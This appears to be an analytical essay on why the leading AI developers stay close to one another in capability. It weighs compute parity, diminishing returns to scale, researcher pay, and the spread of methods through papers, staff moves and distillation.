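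Each additional unit of compute also seems to improve performance less among these models. The estimate of β is 0.47, compared with 0.89 for all the major developers' models together. A narrower range of compute would reduce the share of variation that compute explains, but it would not by itself lower β if the relation were linear. So either returns diminish among large models, or errors in the estimated compute of closed models have lowered the estimate of β, and both are plausible. If the errors are the main cause, the study understates k at the front.

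The company terms for large models at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI lie within 0.22 of one another, which is about the effect of a threefold difference in compute at the lower β. Differences in method between these three companies therefore had effects of the same order as the differences in compute one might expect between them. I would give this result little weight, because the equation has twelve explanatory terms besides its constant for only 61 models, the standard errors are large, and the sample still mixes models from different years.

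The data also end in March 2025. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. With those models included, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Most of the leading models after March 2025 have been reasoning models, so the study describes an approach to building models that developers had begun to move beyond.

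The study supports its own weaker conclusion that no company is likely to stay in front without superior access to compute. A company with that access could still lose to a rival with slightly less.

### What the companies say about compute

People inside the leading companies have made the case for compute more boldly than the researchers have. Kim, who reviewed a memo that OpenAI sent to some of its investors in April 2026, reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that its subject line was "Compute is the ballgame". In the memo, OpenAI put its capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, and said it planned for 30 by 2030. It estimated that Anthropic would grow from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 3 or 4 at the end of 2026 and 7 or 8 at the end of 2027.

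OpenAI also explained why it expected the advantage to build on itself. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI reasoned that new infrastructure trains better models and, with better methods, makes them cheaper to run. The savings pay for better products, which attract more customers, whose money can pay for more infrastructure. The cluster claim is the returns claim with this cycle added as a premise.

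Taken at face value, OpenAI's figures imply that the two companies had nearly equal compute until 2025, and that the period afterwards is a real test of whether compute decides. OpenAI expected its capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts within a year. If that meant 10 to 13 gigawatts in spring 2027, and Anthropic had 4 or 5 by then, R would be between two and about three. OpenAI described its growth as "materially ahead and widening", but the gap in gigawatts can widen while R stays the same, as it would if both companies tripled their capacity.

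OpenAI had obvious reasons to tell investors that it had more compute than Anthropic. Both companies were preparing to go public, and OpenAI was losing customers to Anthropic. Compute was the measure on which it could still claim to lead. Quartz reported that Anthropic's share of American business spending on AI had risen to 40 per cent while OpenAI's had fallen from 50 to 27. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) noted that the memo followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. A few days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026), a second OpenAI memo accused Anthropic of building its story on fear and restriction.

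The projections also include unfinished data centres. Tangermann, in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, cites reports that about half the data centres due to open in the United States faced delay or cancellation.

Much of the memo is about selling AI rather than building the best model. OpenAI called compute "a product constraint" and cited an outside analysis that raised the possibility that Anthropic had limited Mythos to a handful of partners because it lacked the capacity to serve everyone. If so, the company with less compute built a very strong model but could not sell it widely. This supports benn's commercial version of the thesis better than it supports the claim that compute decides who builds the best model.

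Support for this view from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more persuasive because his company had less compute than OpenAI. In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said he still held a view he had written down in 2017 as the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It holds that clever techniques matter little and a few basic inputs matter a great deal. He lists seven inputs, starting with raw compute. The others include the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, and a training objective that keeps working at larger scales.

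Amodei added that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, improves with scale in the same regular way as pre-training. If so, the Mertens study's exclusion of reasoning models matters less than it seems. But his list also implies that two companies with identical chips can differ, since one may have better data.

Despite these views, he did not buy as many chips as he could. He explained that even a slight miscalculation in spending could ruin the company (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's caution therefore reflects its finances and its uncertainty about future demand, and is weak evidence that its leaders doubt the value of compute.

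### Whether anyone predicted parity

Similar amounts of compute are a much stronger explanation for why the leading developers stay close if someone had already forecast them for independent reasons. Without such a forecast, the explanation can look like an excuse for failed predictions that one developer would pull far ahead.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), published in April 2025 as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, estimated how many AI chips the world would produce. Dean divided them among companies using their announced spending and his judgement of which could raise more money. He expected the world's stock to reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, and the largest two or three AI companies to use 15 to 20 per cent each. His more detailed projection assumes for illustration that OpenAI leads, and for Google and Meta it counts only compute for developing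 advanced general AI. It gives these shares of world compute:

| Developer | End of 2024 | Forecast for end of 2027 | OpenAI's compute divided by the developer's, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% | 1 |
| Google | 6% | 16% | 1.25 |
| xAI | 2% | 12% | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% | 1.8 |
| Meta | 4% | 6% | 3.3 |

Elsewhere in the forecast Dean gives xAI 9 per cent, which would raise its ratio to 2.2.

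Dean expected every one of these companies to keep finding money. He expected Microsoft and Amazon to build for OpenAI and Anthropic, Google and xAI to support their own expansion with revenue, and only Meta to fall behind, because its largely free models would earn too little. His projections for 2025 spending on AI servers differed by less than a factor of two: $56 billion at Microsoft, $48 billion at Amazon, $44 billion at Google, $35 billion at Meta and $30 billion at xAI.

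Musk's forecast that 100,000 H100 chips would put xAI ahead shows why such a comparison is needed. By Dean's estimates, OpenAI was using about 460,000 by the end of 2024, apparently including a single cluster of about 100,000, while xAI had about 200,000. Given these numbers, someone who believed that compute decides who leads would have expected xAI to trail OpenAI, as it did. The failure of Musk's forecast is therefore stronger evidence against his estimate of xAI's relative compute than against the view that compute decides.

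There is also an economic reason to doubt that high costs would leave one winner. In a set of slides titled *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Neil Thompson, a co-author of the study of 809 models, considers what happens if only big models have advanced capabilities. He calls the result a natural monopoly but describes it as a few big companies dominating, which fits the entry claim rather than the cluster claim.

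*AI 2027* also assumes that the best models speed up their owner's research. In the supplement, the leading company's AI systems multiply the speed of its research by 4 in early 2027 and by 2,000 at the end of the year. At those speeds, a head start of a few weeks could matter far more than the difference between 20 and 16 per cent of the world's compute. So Dean forecast that the leaders would have similar amounts of compute without forecasting a close race.

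His forecast also came late, because rivals had been catching each new leader since early 2024 and people were already puzzled by it. In the forum thread *Things that confuse me about the current AI market*, one contributor took Meta's release of Llama 405B as a sign that the models of the time involved no valuable secrets, but thought the top three companies might still hold some that would appear only in their next models. This explanation differs from equal compute, and it shows that parity was not the obvious prediction at the time.

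The appeal to similar compute is therefore only partly an after-the-fact defense of the view that compute decides. Dean had independent reasons to expect several companies to have comparable compute, and he published them before most of the period he described. The inference from comparable compute to a close race came later.

This view still needs a limit on how large a difference in compute counts as "similar". Google's ratio of 1.25 in the table is about a third of a doubling, so a large k is compatible with a small gap there. Meta's ratio of 3.3 is 1.7 doublings. If Meta drew level with OpenAI despite that difference, a defender of parity could call their compute similar only by accepting that almost two doublings have very little effect, which is the irrelevance explanation.

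## The view that skill and method count for more than compute

The irrelevance explanation can be true even if compute has value, as long as a doubling of it (k in the earlier formula) matters little compared with differences in methods, data and staff (m). A developer with twice its rival's chips could then easily finish behind. Almost nobody thinks compute is irrelevant at every level, and the people who come closest to accepting the irrelevance explanation do so for quite different reasons.

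### Who holds it

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, now at his own company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), comes closest to saying that compute stops mattering above a minimum. He told Patel in November 2025 that research needs some compute, but that it was "far from obvious" that the largest amount is necessary. He pointed to the discoveries behind today's models. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, needed two graphics processors. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design that language models still use, described experiments that each needed at most 64 processors, which Sutskever put at roughly two of today's chips.

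Sutskever had a reason to hold this view, since SSI had raised only $3 billion. He argued that larger companies have less compute for research than their budgets suggest, because they use some of it to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. Patel replied that public estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments at $5–6 billion a year, more than SSI had raised in total. He also asked how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer, since researchers adopted the transformer only as it kept working at larger scales. Sutskever thought SSI had enough compute to prove its ideas. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives some support to Patel's doubt, citing a literature survey that found scaling estimates from small models unreliable.

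Sutskever also conceded that much more compute helps to build the very best system, especially when everyone works within the same paradigm. Because the five leading developers mostly do, his argument better explains how an outsider might overtake them than why they are close to one another. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but "something important" would still be missing.

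A second group thinks talent and research judgement matter most. The investment firm Sequoia Capital called talent "the new bottleneck" in *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* (2025) and concluded that large clusters alone were insufficient. It named SSI, Thinking Machines and the Chinese developer DeepSeek as newcomers that claimed talent as their main advantage. But Sequoia tied talent's new importance to compute becoming more abundant. If every serious competitor has plenty of chips, staff may decide their ranking even though compute still matters a great deal. This is close to the parity explanation.

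The computer scientist Sara Hooker puts more weight on method. Her 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, takes up what she calls a decades-old debate about whether bigger is always better. Her later paper, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, gives examples of small models that beat far larger ones. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, reports one of these examples, Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of its parameters.

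The example shows that a model's size is a poor guide to its quality, but training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as on size. By the formula C = 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, a model with 4.5 per cent of another's parameters uses the same compute if it trains on 22 times as much text. Aya is also the newer model, so it benefited from progress that the whole field shared.

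Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong path to human-level intelligence, however much compute goes into them. Even if he is right, his view doesn't explain the order of the five developers, because all of them build on language models. It could explain why they are close if they were all approaching the same limit. In that case progress at the frontier should be slowing, but the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen faster since 2024 than before.

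### How a fixed budget could catch up

Diminishing returns offer a more precise reason to expect small gaps. Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson set out the argument in their 2025 paper *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. "Meek" models are those that a developer trains or runs on a limited budget. The researchers start from a formula for a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token:

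L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute, and 1.7 is the loss that would remain however much compute was used, because text is partly unpredictable.

The researchers then compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run with a leader that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Each year, cheaper hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make that computation 2.8 times as effective. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8), and the leader's grows 14-fold (3.92 × 3.57).

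At the start, $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ operations, which leaves both models 0.85 above the floor. After t years the gap between them is

gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

which gives these values:

| Year | Leader's spending on the run | Fixed-budget model's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
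| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $581,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $338 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 15 | $196 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.034 |

The leader pulls ahead at first because its loss falls faster. Soon it has little loss left to remove, while the fixed-budget model keeps improving through the progress they share. The gap peaks after 3.3 years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much as the fixed-budget model. By year 10 the leader is spending 338,000 times as much, but its advantage is smaller than in year 1.

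The date of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the researchers put the peak at about ten years. The last row shows that a leader could not keep multiplying its spending for long. But the researchers found that stopping this growth after five years made little difference, because by then extra spending was adding very little.

They also calculated how much text a perfect statistical observer would need to tell which model predicts it better, with a 5 per cent chance of error. Their formula gives about 2.65 divided by the gap, which is 13 tokens at the peak, 30 in year 10 and 79 in year 15. The models become harder to tell apart, but even 79 tokens is only a short paragraph.

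The evidence from real models is mixed, and Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson called their data inconclusive. They found that models within a fixed price range were quickly catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice test used in the study of 809 models. Among models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing.

Unlike the two developers in the model, none of the five leading developers has a fixed budget. Suppose two rivals increase their spending at the same rate and one always has twice the other's compute. By the same formula, the richer one's loss above the floor is always about 10 per cent lower (2^−0.155 ≈ 0.90). Since that loss is shrinking, the absolute gap shrinks too. If the richer rival were the leader in the table, its advantage in year 10 would be less than 0.002. This is about the strongest support the irrelevance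 explanation can get from diminishing returns.

### Whether a small gap in loss matters

But a small difference in loss can be a large difference in useful ability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson cite losses of 5.16 for GPT-2 and 4.36 for GPT-3, a fall of about 16 per cent. The philosopher Toby Ord stresses in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* how quickly returns diminish, but he describes GPT-3's text as qualitatively superior and says it showed signs of concepts beyond GPT-2.

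A year later, the three researchers and two colleagues revised the argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They examine which measures of performance converge when one developer's compute grows exponentially faster than another's. They prove that any measure converges if it has an upper limit and more compute never lowers it. A test score, for example, cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the developer whose compute grows more slowly eventually gets close to whatever limit the leader has already reached. Measures without a limit converge only if they grow extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

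The same models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose a task consists of independent steps, and a model fails each step with probability ε. The number of steps it can complete half the time is about

n = 0.69 / ε

A model that fails 1 per cent of steps can manage a task of about 69 steps, and one that fails 0.5 per cent can manage about 138, so a gain of half a percentage point in accuracy per step doubles the length of a manageable task. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who checks an AI system's code every few hours and wants fewer errors between checks. She will eventually notice little difference between the models, but an engineer who wants to hand over the longest possible task will keep benefiting from the larger one.

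If the error per step is proportional to the loss above the floor, the conclusion from the table is reversed. The leader could handle tasks 1.2 times as long as the fixed-budget model could in year 1, and about seven times as long in year 10, even though the gap in loss would be smaller.

However, the reply is weaker than it looks when rivals have steady budgets. A developer with twice the compute would have a model that could handle tasks only 11 per cent longer (2^0.155 ≈ 1.11), and that advantage would stay the same over time. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error, and so doubling the length of the task, takes roughly 90 times the training compute. Someone who thinks k is small can therefore accept their whole argument, because an unlimited measure makes the advantage last without making it large.

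The weakest part of this argument is the exponent, which comes from pre-training. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, points out that the industry has applied the word "scaling" in turn to parameters, compute, data, reinforcement learning and the time a model spends on an answer. The scaling relation is clear only for parameters, a fixed kind of text and the loss on that text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson were unsure that their conclusion would hold for models that learn by reinforcement or from AI-generated data, because such models can learn skills that imitating human text doesn't teach. Returns to compute in that kind of training could be much higher or lower than the exponent of 0.155 implies.

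### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. If a company can take the lead with less compute in its final training run, something other than the size of that run must decide who leads.

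Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) focuses on post-training, the training that follows pre-training and includes the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reasoning methods then made post-training so much more productive that, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer could get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a developer spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million and leave post-training at $2 million.

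OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments, which take more compute on larger models. Competition also gave OpenAI a reason not to wait. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

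In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate how much benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, scored on or above that trend, so its disappointing reception doesn't show that pre-training had stopped working. On this reading, more pre-training still brought the usual improvement, but researchers had found a cheaper way to get a larger one.

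OpenAI also used compute to develop and test the methods that saved training compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports indicating that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

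The $4 billion increase is about 22 times the $180 million saved on the run in Epoch AI's illustration. OpenAI did not spend the whole increase on GPT-5, and the estimates rely on leaked projections, but the comparison shows how little can be learned about a developer's use of compute from the final run. The GPT-5 case is therefore strong evidence against ranking developers by their largest training runs, but much weaker evidence against ranking them by their total compute.

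How much this weakens the case for parity depends on whether OpenAI needed that much compute to find the new methods. Sutskever suggested that the reasoning work behind o1 was not especially compute-heavy, and Barnett's list of pre-training improvements includes many that took little compute to discover. If the crucial experiments took little compute, a rival with half as much could have made the same discovery. But if OpenAI had to try hundreds of compute-heavy ideas to find one that worked, the discovery was partly a result of its compute, as a defender of parity would argue. Only the companies have the records that would settle this.

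Epoch AI expected the break in the pattern to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the total, and increasing it further would then cost as much as increasing pre-training compute had. In September 2025, Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### What researchers' pay shows

In the summer of 2025, Meta began offering AI researchers very large pay packages. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'* cites reports of packages worth $100–200 million, though Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called those figures inaccurate by themselves. If companies that can afford almost any number of chips pay this much for one person, talented researchers seem to be scarcer than compute.

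Zuckerberg's explanation for the hiring, however, depends on Meta's spending on compute. In an interview that Siegler quotes in *Meta's AI Relativity Theory*, Zuckerberg said a company about to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should do whatever it takes to hire the "50 or 70" best researchers. He said their pay was "still quite small" beside the overall investment.

Simple arithmetic supports his claim. Suppose Meta spends $200 billion on compute, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean, and pays a researcher $200 million. The researcher covers that cost by making the compute just 0.1 per cent more productive. At a company with $2 billion of compute, the same researcher would have to make it 10 per cent more productive. Very high pay could therefore be due to the amount of compute a company has as easily as to a researcher's exceptional ability.

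A pay package of $200 million is also weak evidence about who will lead, because it makes sense whether a researcher improves efficiency by 0.1 per cent or by 1 per cent. If each of 70 researchers improved it by 0.1 per cent, and the gains compounded, effective compute would rise by 7 per cent, or a tenth of a doubling. A rival with slightly more chips could cancel that. If each improved it by 1 per cent, effective compute would double (1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2.0). Hiring would then be a much cheaper way to get ahead, since it would cost $14 billion in pay instead of another $200 billion in chips.

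Companies may also value small improvements for commercial reasons. Fogelson and colleagues note that when a contract goes to whichever model performs best, a tiny advantage can win all of it. A company might then pay a researcher far more than their improvement to the model would suggest, and it might pay extra to keep them from joining a rival.

Pay would be better evidence if companies with very different chip fleets bid for the same people. If researchers are valuable mainly because they make a large fleet more productive, companies with few chips should drop out of the bidding early, but if ideas matter more than the chips available to test them, they should bid nearly as much as larger rivals, as far as their investors allow. Siegler mentions reports that OpenAI matched some of Meta's offers, but OpenAI also has a very large fleet.

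Researchers' requests may be better evidence than their pay of how much compute matters. Zuckerberg said recruits wanted "the fewest number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs", and he presented compute per researcher as one of Meta's main attractions. He was recruiting at the time, so he had good reason to advertise Meta's chips. But if he described their wishes accurately, the people whose skill is supposed to outweigh compute think they can do better work with more of it, even at companies that already have far more compute than any plausible minimum.

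## The view that knowledge spreads too fast for anyone to keep a lead

According to the diffusion explanation, the leading AI developers stay close because they copy one another's methods. Compute could then matter a great deal, and the leaders could still be close even with unequal amounts of it. A company with many more chips would run more experiments and find better methods first, but its rivals would be using those methods a few months later. Equal compute and unimportant compute look like the only possible explanations only if each developer has to make its own discoveries.

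Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts the idea into a model of two countries, a leader and a follower, that might agree to pause AI development. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction δ of the capability gap each month:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

Diffusion is therefore strongest when the follower is far behind, and it weakens as the follower catches up. In a simpler version of Gan's model, the leader moves at a steady speed v, and the follower's own research moves it at a slower steady speed u. The gap widens until diffusion makes up the difference in speed, after which the follower stays (1 − u/v)/δ months behind.

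Gan sets the diffusion rate, δ, at about 0.106 per month and assumes that four times the research compute doubles the speed of progress. A follower with a quarter of the leader's compute would then settle about 4.7 months behind. Without diffusion, it would fall another six months behind every year.

Nobody has measured δ, however. Gan chose a value at which a follower six months behind would need a year to catch a leader that had stopped, and took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion, but that number follows from the same assumptions, so it is not evidence of how much copying happens.

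### Which copying narrows a gap

A method that everyone copies helps everyone, so copying narrows the gap between rivals only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this point to developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If a technique makes both sides' compute five times as productive, the tenfold gap remains. If only the follower gains, because the leader was already using the technique, the gap in effective compute shrinks to twofold.

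Two-way copying can still keep developers with equal compute together, because it evens out their luck. Suppose one company's discoveries in a year multiply its effective compute by eight, while its rival's discoveries double the rival's. The luckier company ends the year with a fourfold advantage if both keep their methods secret, but no advantage if they copy everything from each other. In the formula used earlier, copying methods pushes m towards zero but doesn't change k × log₂(R), the part of the gap that comes from training with more chips. A follower needs a substitute for compute to reduce that part.

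Epoch AI considers three routes for a developer short of compute: inventing better methods than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of their models. Only invention could put it ahead. A shortage of compute does push companies to be efficient and try risky ideas, and DeepSeek's researchers devised a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. But testing ideas takes a lot of compute, and some inventions, such as the transformer, save more compute the larger the training run. Richer companies also pay more, with junior researchers earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI concludes that companies with more compute are probably better placed to invent methods, since OpenAI and Google developed most of the notable recent ones.

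### Papers and people

Published research reaches leaders and followers alike, so it does poorly on the symmetry test. But companies have started to hold research back. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers to stop competitors from benefiting (cited in Nolan (2026), *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Google and Meta each trailed the leading model by about six months in June 2026, so a delay of that length could matter if rivals had no other way to learn the same things.

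Efficiency differed widely between developers in the study of 809 models, so some know-how clearly doesn't spread. But Mertens and colleagues also found that the compute needed to reach a modest level of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 in under three years. Reaching a level that others have already passed can take far less compute than getting there first, as the diffusion explanation requires.

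Researchers who change employers can take unpublished knowledge with them. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, according to Zeki Data figures reported by Nolan. In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic, within a day of each other. Wayt reports in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers left SpaceXAI after SpaceX bought xAI in February, and that Meta hired some of them.

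These moves don't consistently favour followers. By Zeki's count, Anthropic hired 22 people in 2025 for every one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. Google DeepMind's ratio had fallen to about 2 by the third quarter of 2026. Much of the knowledge that left Google therefore went to the two companies ahead of it. But one departing employee can reveal an important method, so Anthropic's high ratio doesn't mean its methods stay secret.

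Fortune (2025) reports that Google DeepMind has also held some researchers to noncompete clauses of six to twelve months. The median leading model has stayed ahead for only about seven weeks, so a researcher who waits six months probably brings a new employer methods that no longer give anyone a lead.

Meta provides the best evidence that hiring rivals' staff helps a developer catch up. In July 2025 it began recruiting researchers aggressively from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was 11.9 points behind the best model on Epoch AI's index. In April 2026, nine months after the hiring began, its Muse Spark was 3.3 points behind. But Meta was also spending heavily on compute, so the gain can't be attributed to the new staff alone.

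### The copying of reasoning models

A company can also learn just by seeing that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister first broke it in 1954. The usual example in AI is OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. OpenAI released a preview version on 12 September 2024 and the full version on 5 December. Epoch AI's scores show how long each rival took to match them, counted for o1 from the 17 December edition that Epoch AI tested:

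| Developer | First to match o1-preview (135.9) | Delay | First to match o1 (142.7) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (136.3) | 4 months | Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.9) | 3 months |
| xAI | Grok 3 (139.1) | 5 months | Grok 4 (147.1) | 7 months |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.8) | 5 months | Claude Opus 4 (143.1) | 5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark (154.6) | 19 months | Muse Spark (154.6) | 16 months |

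The method may have spread much faster. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If so, most of Anthropic's five-month delay came from training and releasing a good model rather than from figuring out how o1 worked.

It is also hard to tell copying from independent work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that by mid-2024 every major developer was already publishing research on giving models more compute while they answer. Rivals could therefore have been building their own reasoning models before o1 came out. One version of the four-minute-mile account cites intense competition, a shared pool of ideas, and roughly similar access to money and compute. This version combines diffusion with parity, and the o1 case cannot separate the two, because companies with similar compute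 and the same ideas would probably reach similar results without copying anything.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a clearer example. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team, knowing only the outline of its design, built a system that came fairly close to it within seven months. The team's system scored about 80 on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and used roughly half the training compute.

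The strongest evidence against very fast diffusion is that Meta took 19 months to release a model that matched even o1-preview. Meta had plenty of chips, and DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 for anyone to download. Meta still took almost 15 months after that, evidently because it had access to the method but couldn't put it to use.

Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for having a tenth of the compute. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if copying could replace research. The leaders can also copy the followers, especially when the followers publish their models. Epoch AI also cites an estimate from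 economics that a firm's market value rises by 2–3 per cent when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent. That is a substantial benefit, but market value is only a very indirect measure of what a company can build.

### How much distillation is worth

Distillation is the most plausible substitute for compute because it gives the follower some of what the leader's training produced. The term originally meant training one model to match another's probabilities for every possible output. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that people now mostly use it to mean training on text that a stronger model has written.

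Distillation can happen quickly and on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during its campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Just Security reported that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee. Anthropic has a stake in how people read these figures, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are.

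Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens this way, assuming 10,000 per exchange. On the same assumption, DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 billion. For comparison, about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with these results on two mathematics tests and a science test:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
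|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 per cent on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The compute saved by distillation also varies by test. Epoch AI found that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH.

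Evidence from broader sets of tests points to smaller savings. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training process, so sixfold is an upper bound on the savings from distillation. People preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini, which Epoch AI treats as a distilled model, only about 56 per cent of the time. That comparison understates the gap between them, since GPT-5 mini scores 4.2 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about three and a half months of progress.

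Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this patchy evidence that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. If "several" means three to five, the follower is still one to 1.7 doublings short. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in general use, and leaders can keep their best models private. Strong reasoning usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, and the follower still needs compute for that. Epoch AI thinks compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, but does not rule out that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could make up the difference.

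Cutting off access to the leaders' models might not change much. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects developers to keep turning to open-weight models as teachers, which removes the need for Claude or GPT. Interconnected argues that losing distillation would be only a temporary setback, mainly for China's independent developers rather than its large technology companies. If so, distillation saves followers time and money, but they could keep up without it.

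### Copying among the five leaders

Evidence of copying among the five American developers is thinner, and most of it concerns the two furthest behind. In April 2026 Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). He also testified that "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies", according to TechRound, which cited The New York Times. Musk had a reason to present the practice as normal, and his remark doesn't show how much OpenAI, Google or Anthropic do it. Even with distillation, xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta was at least eight months behind the front in April 2026.

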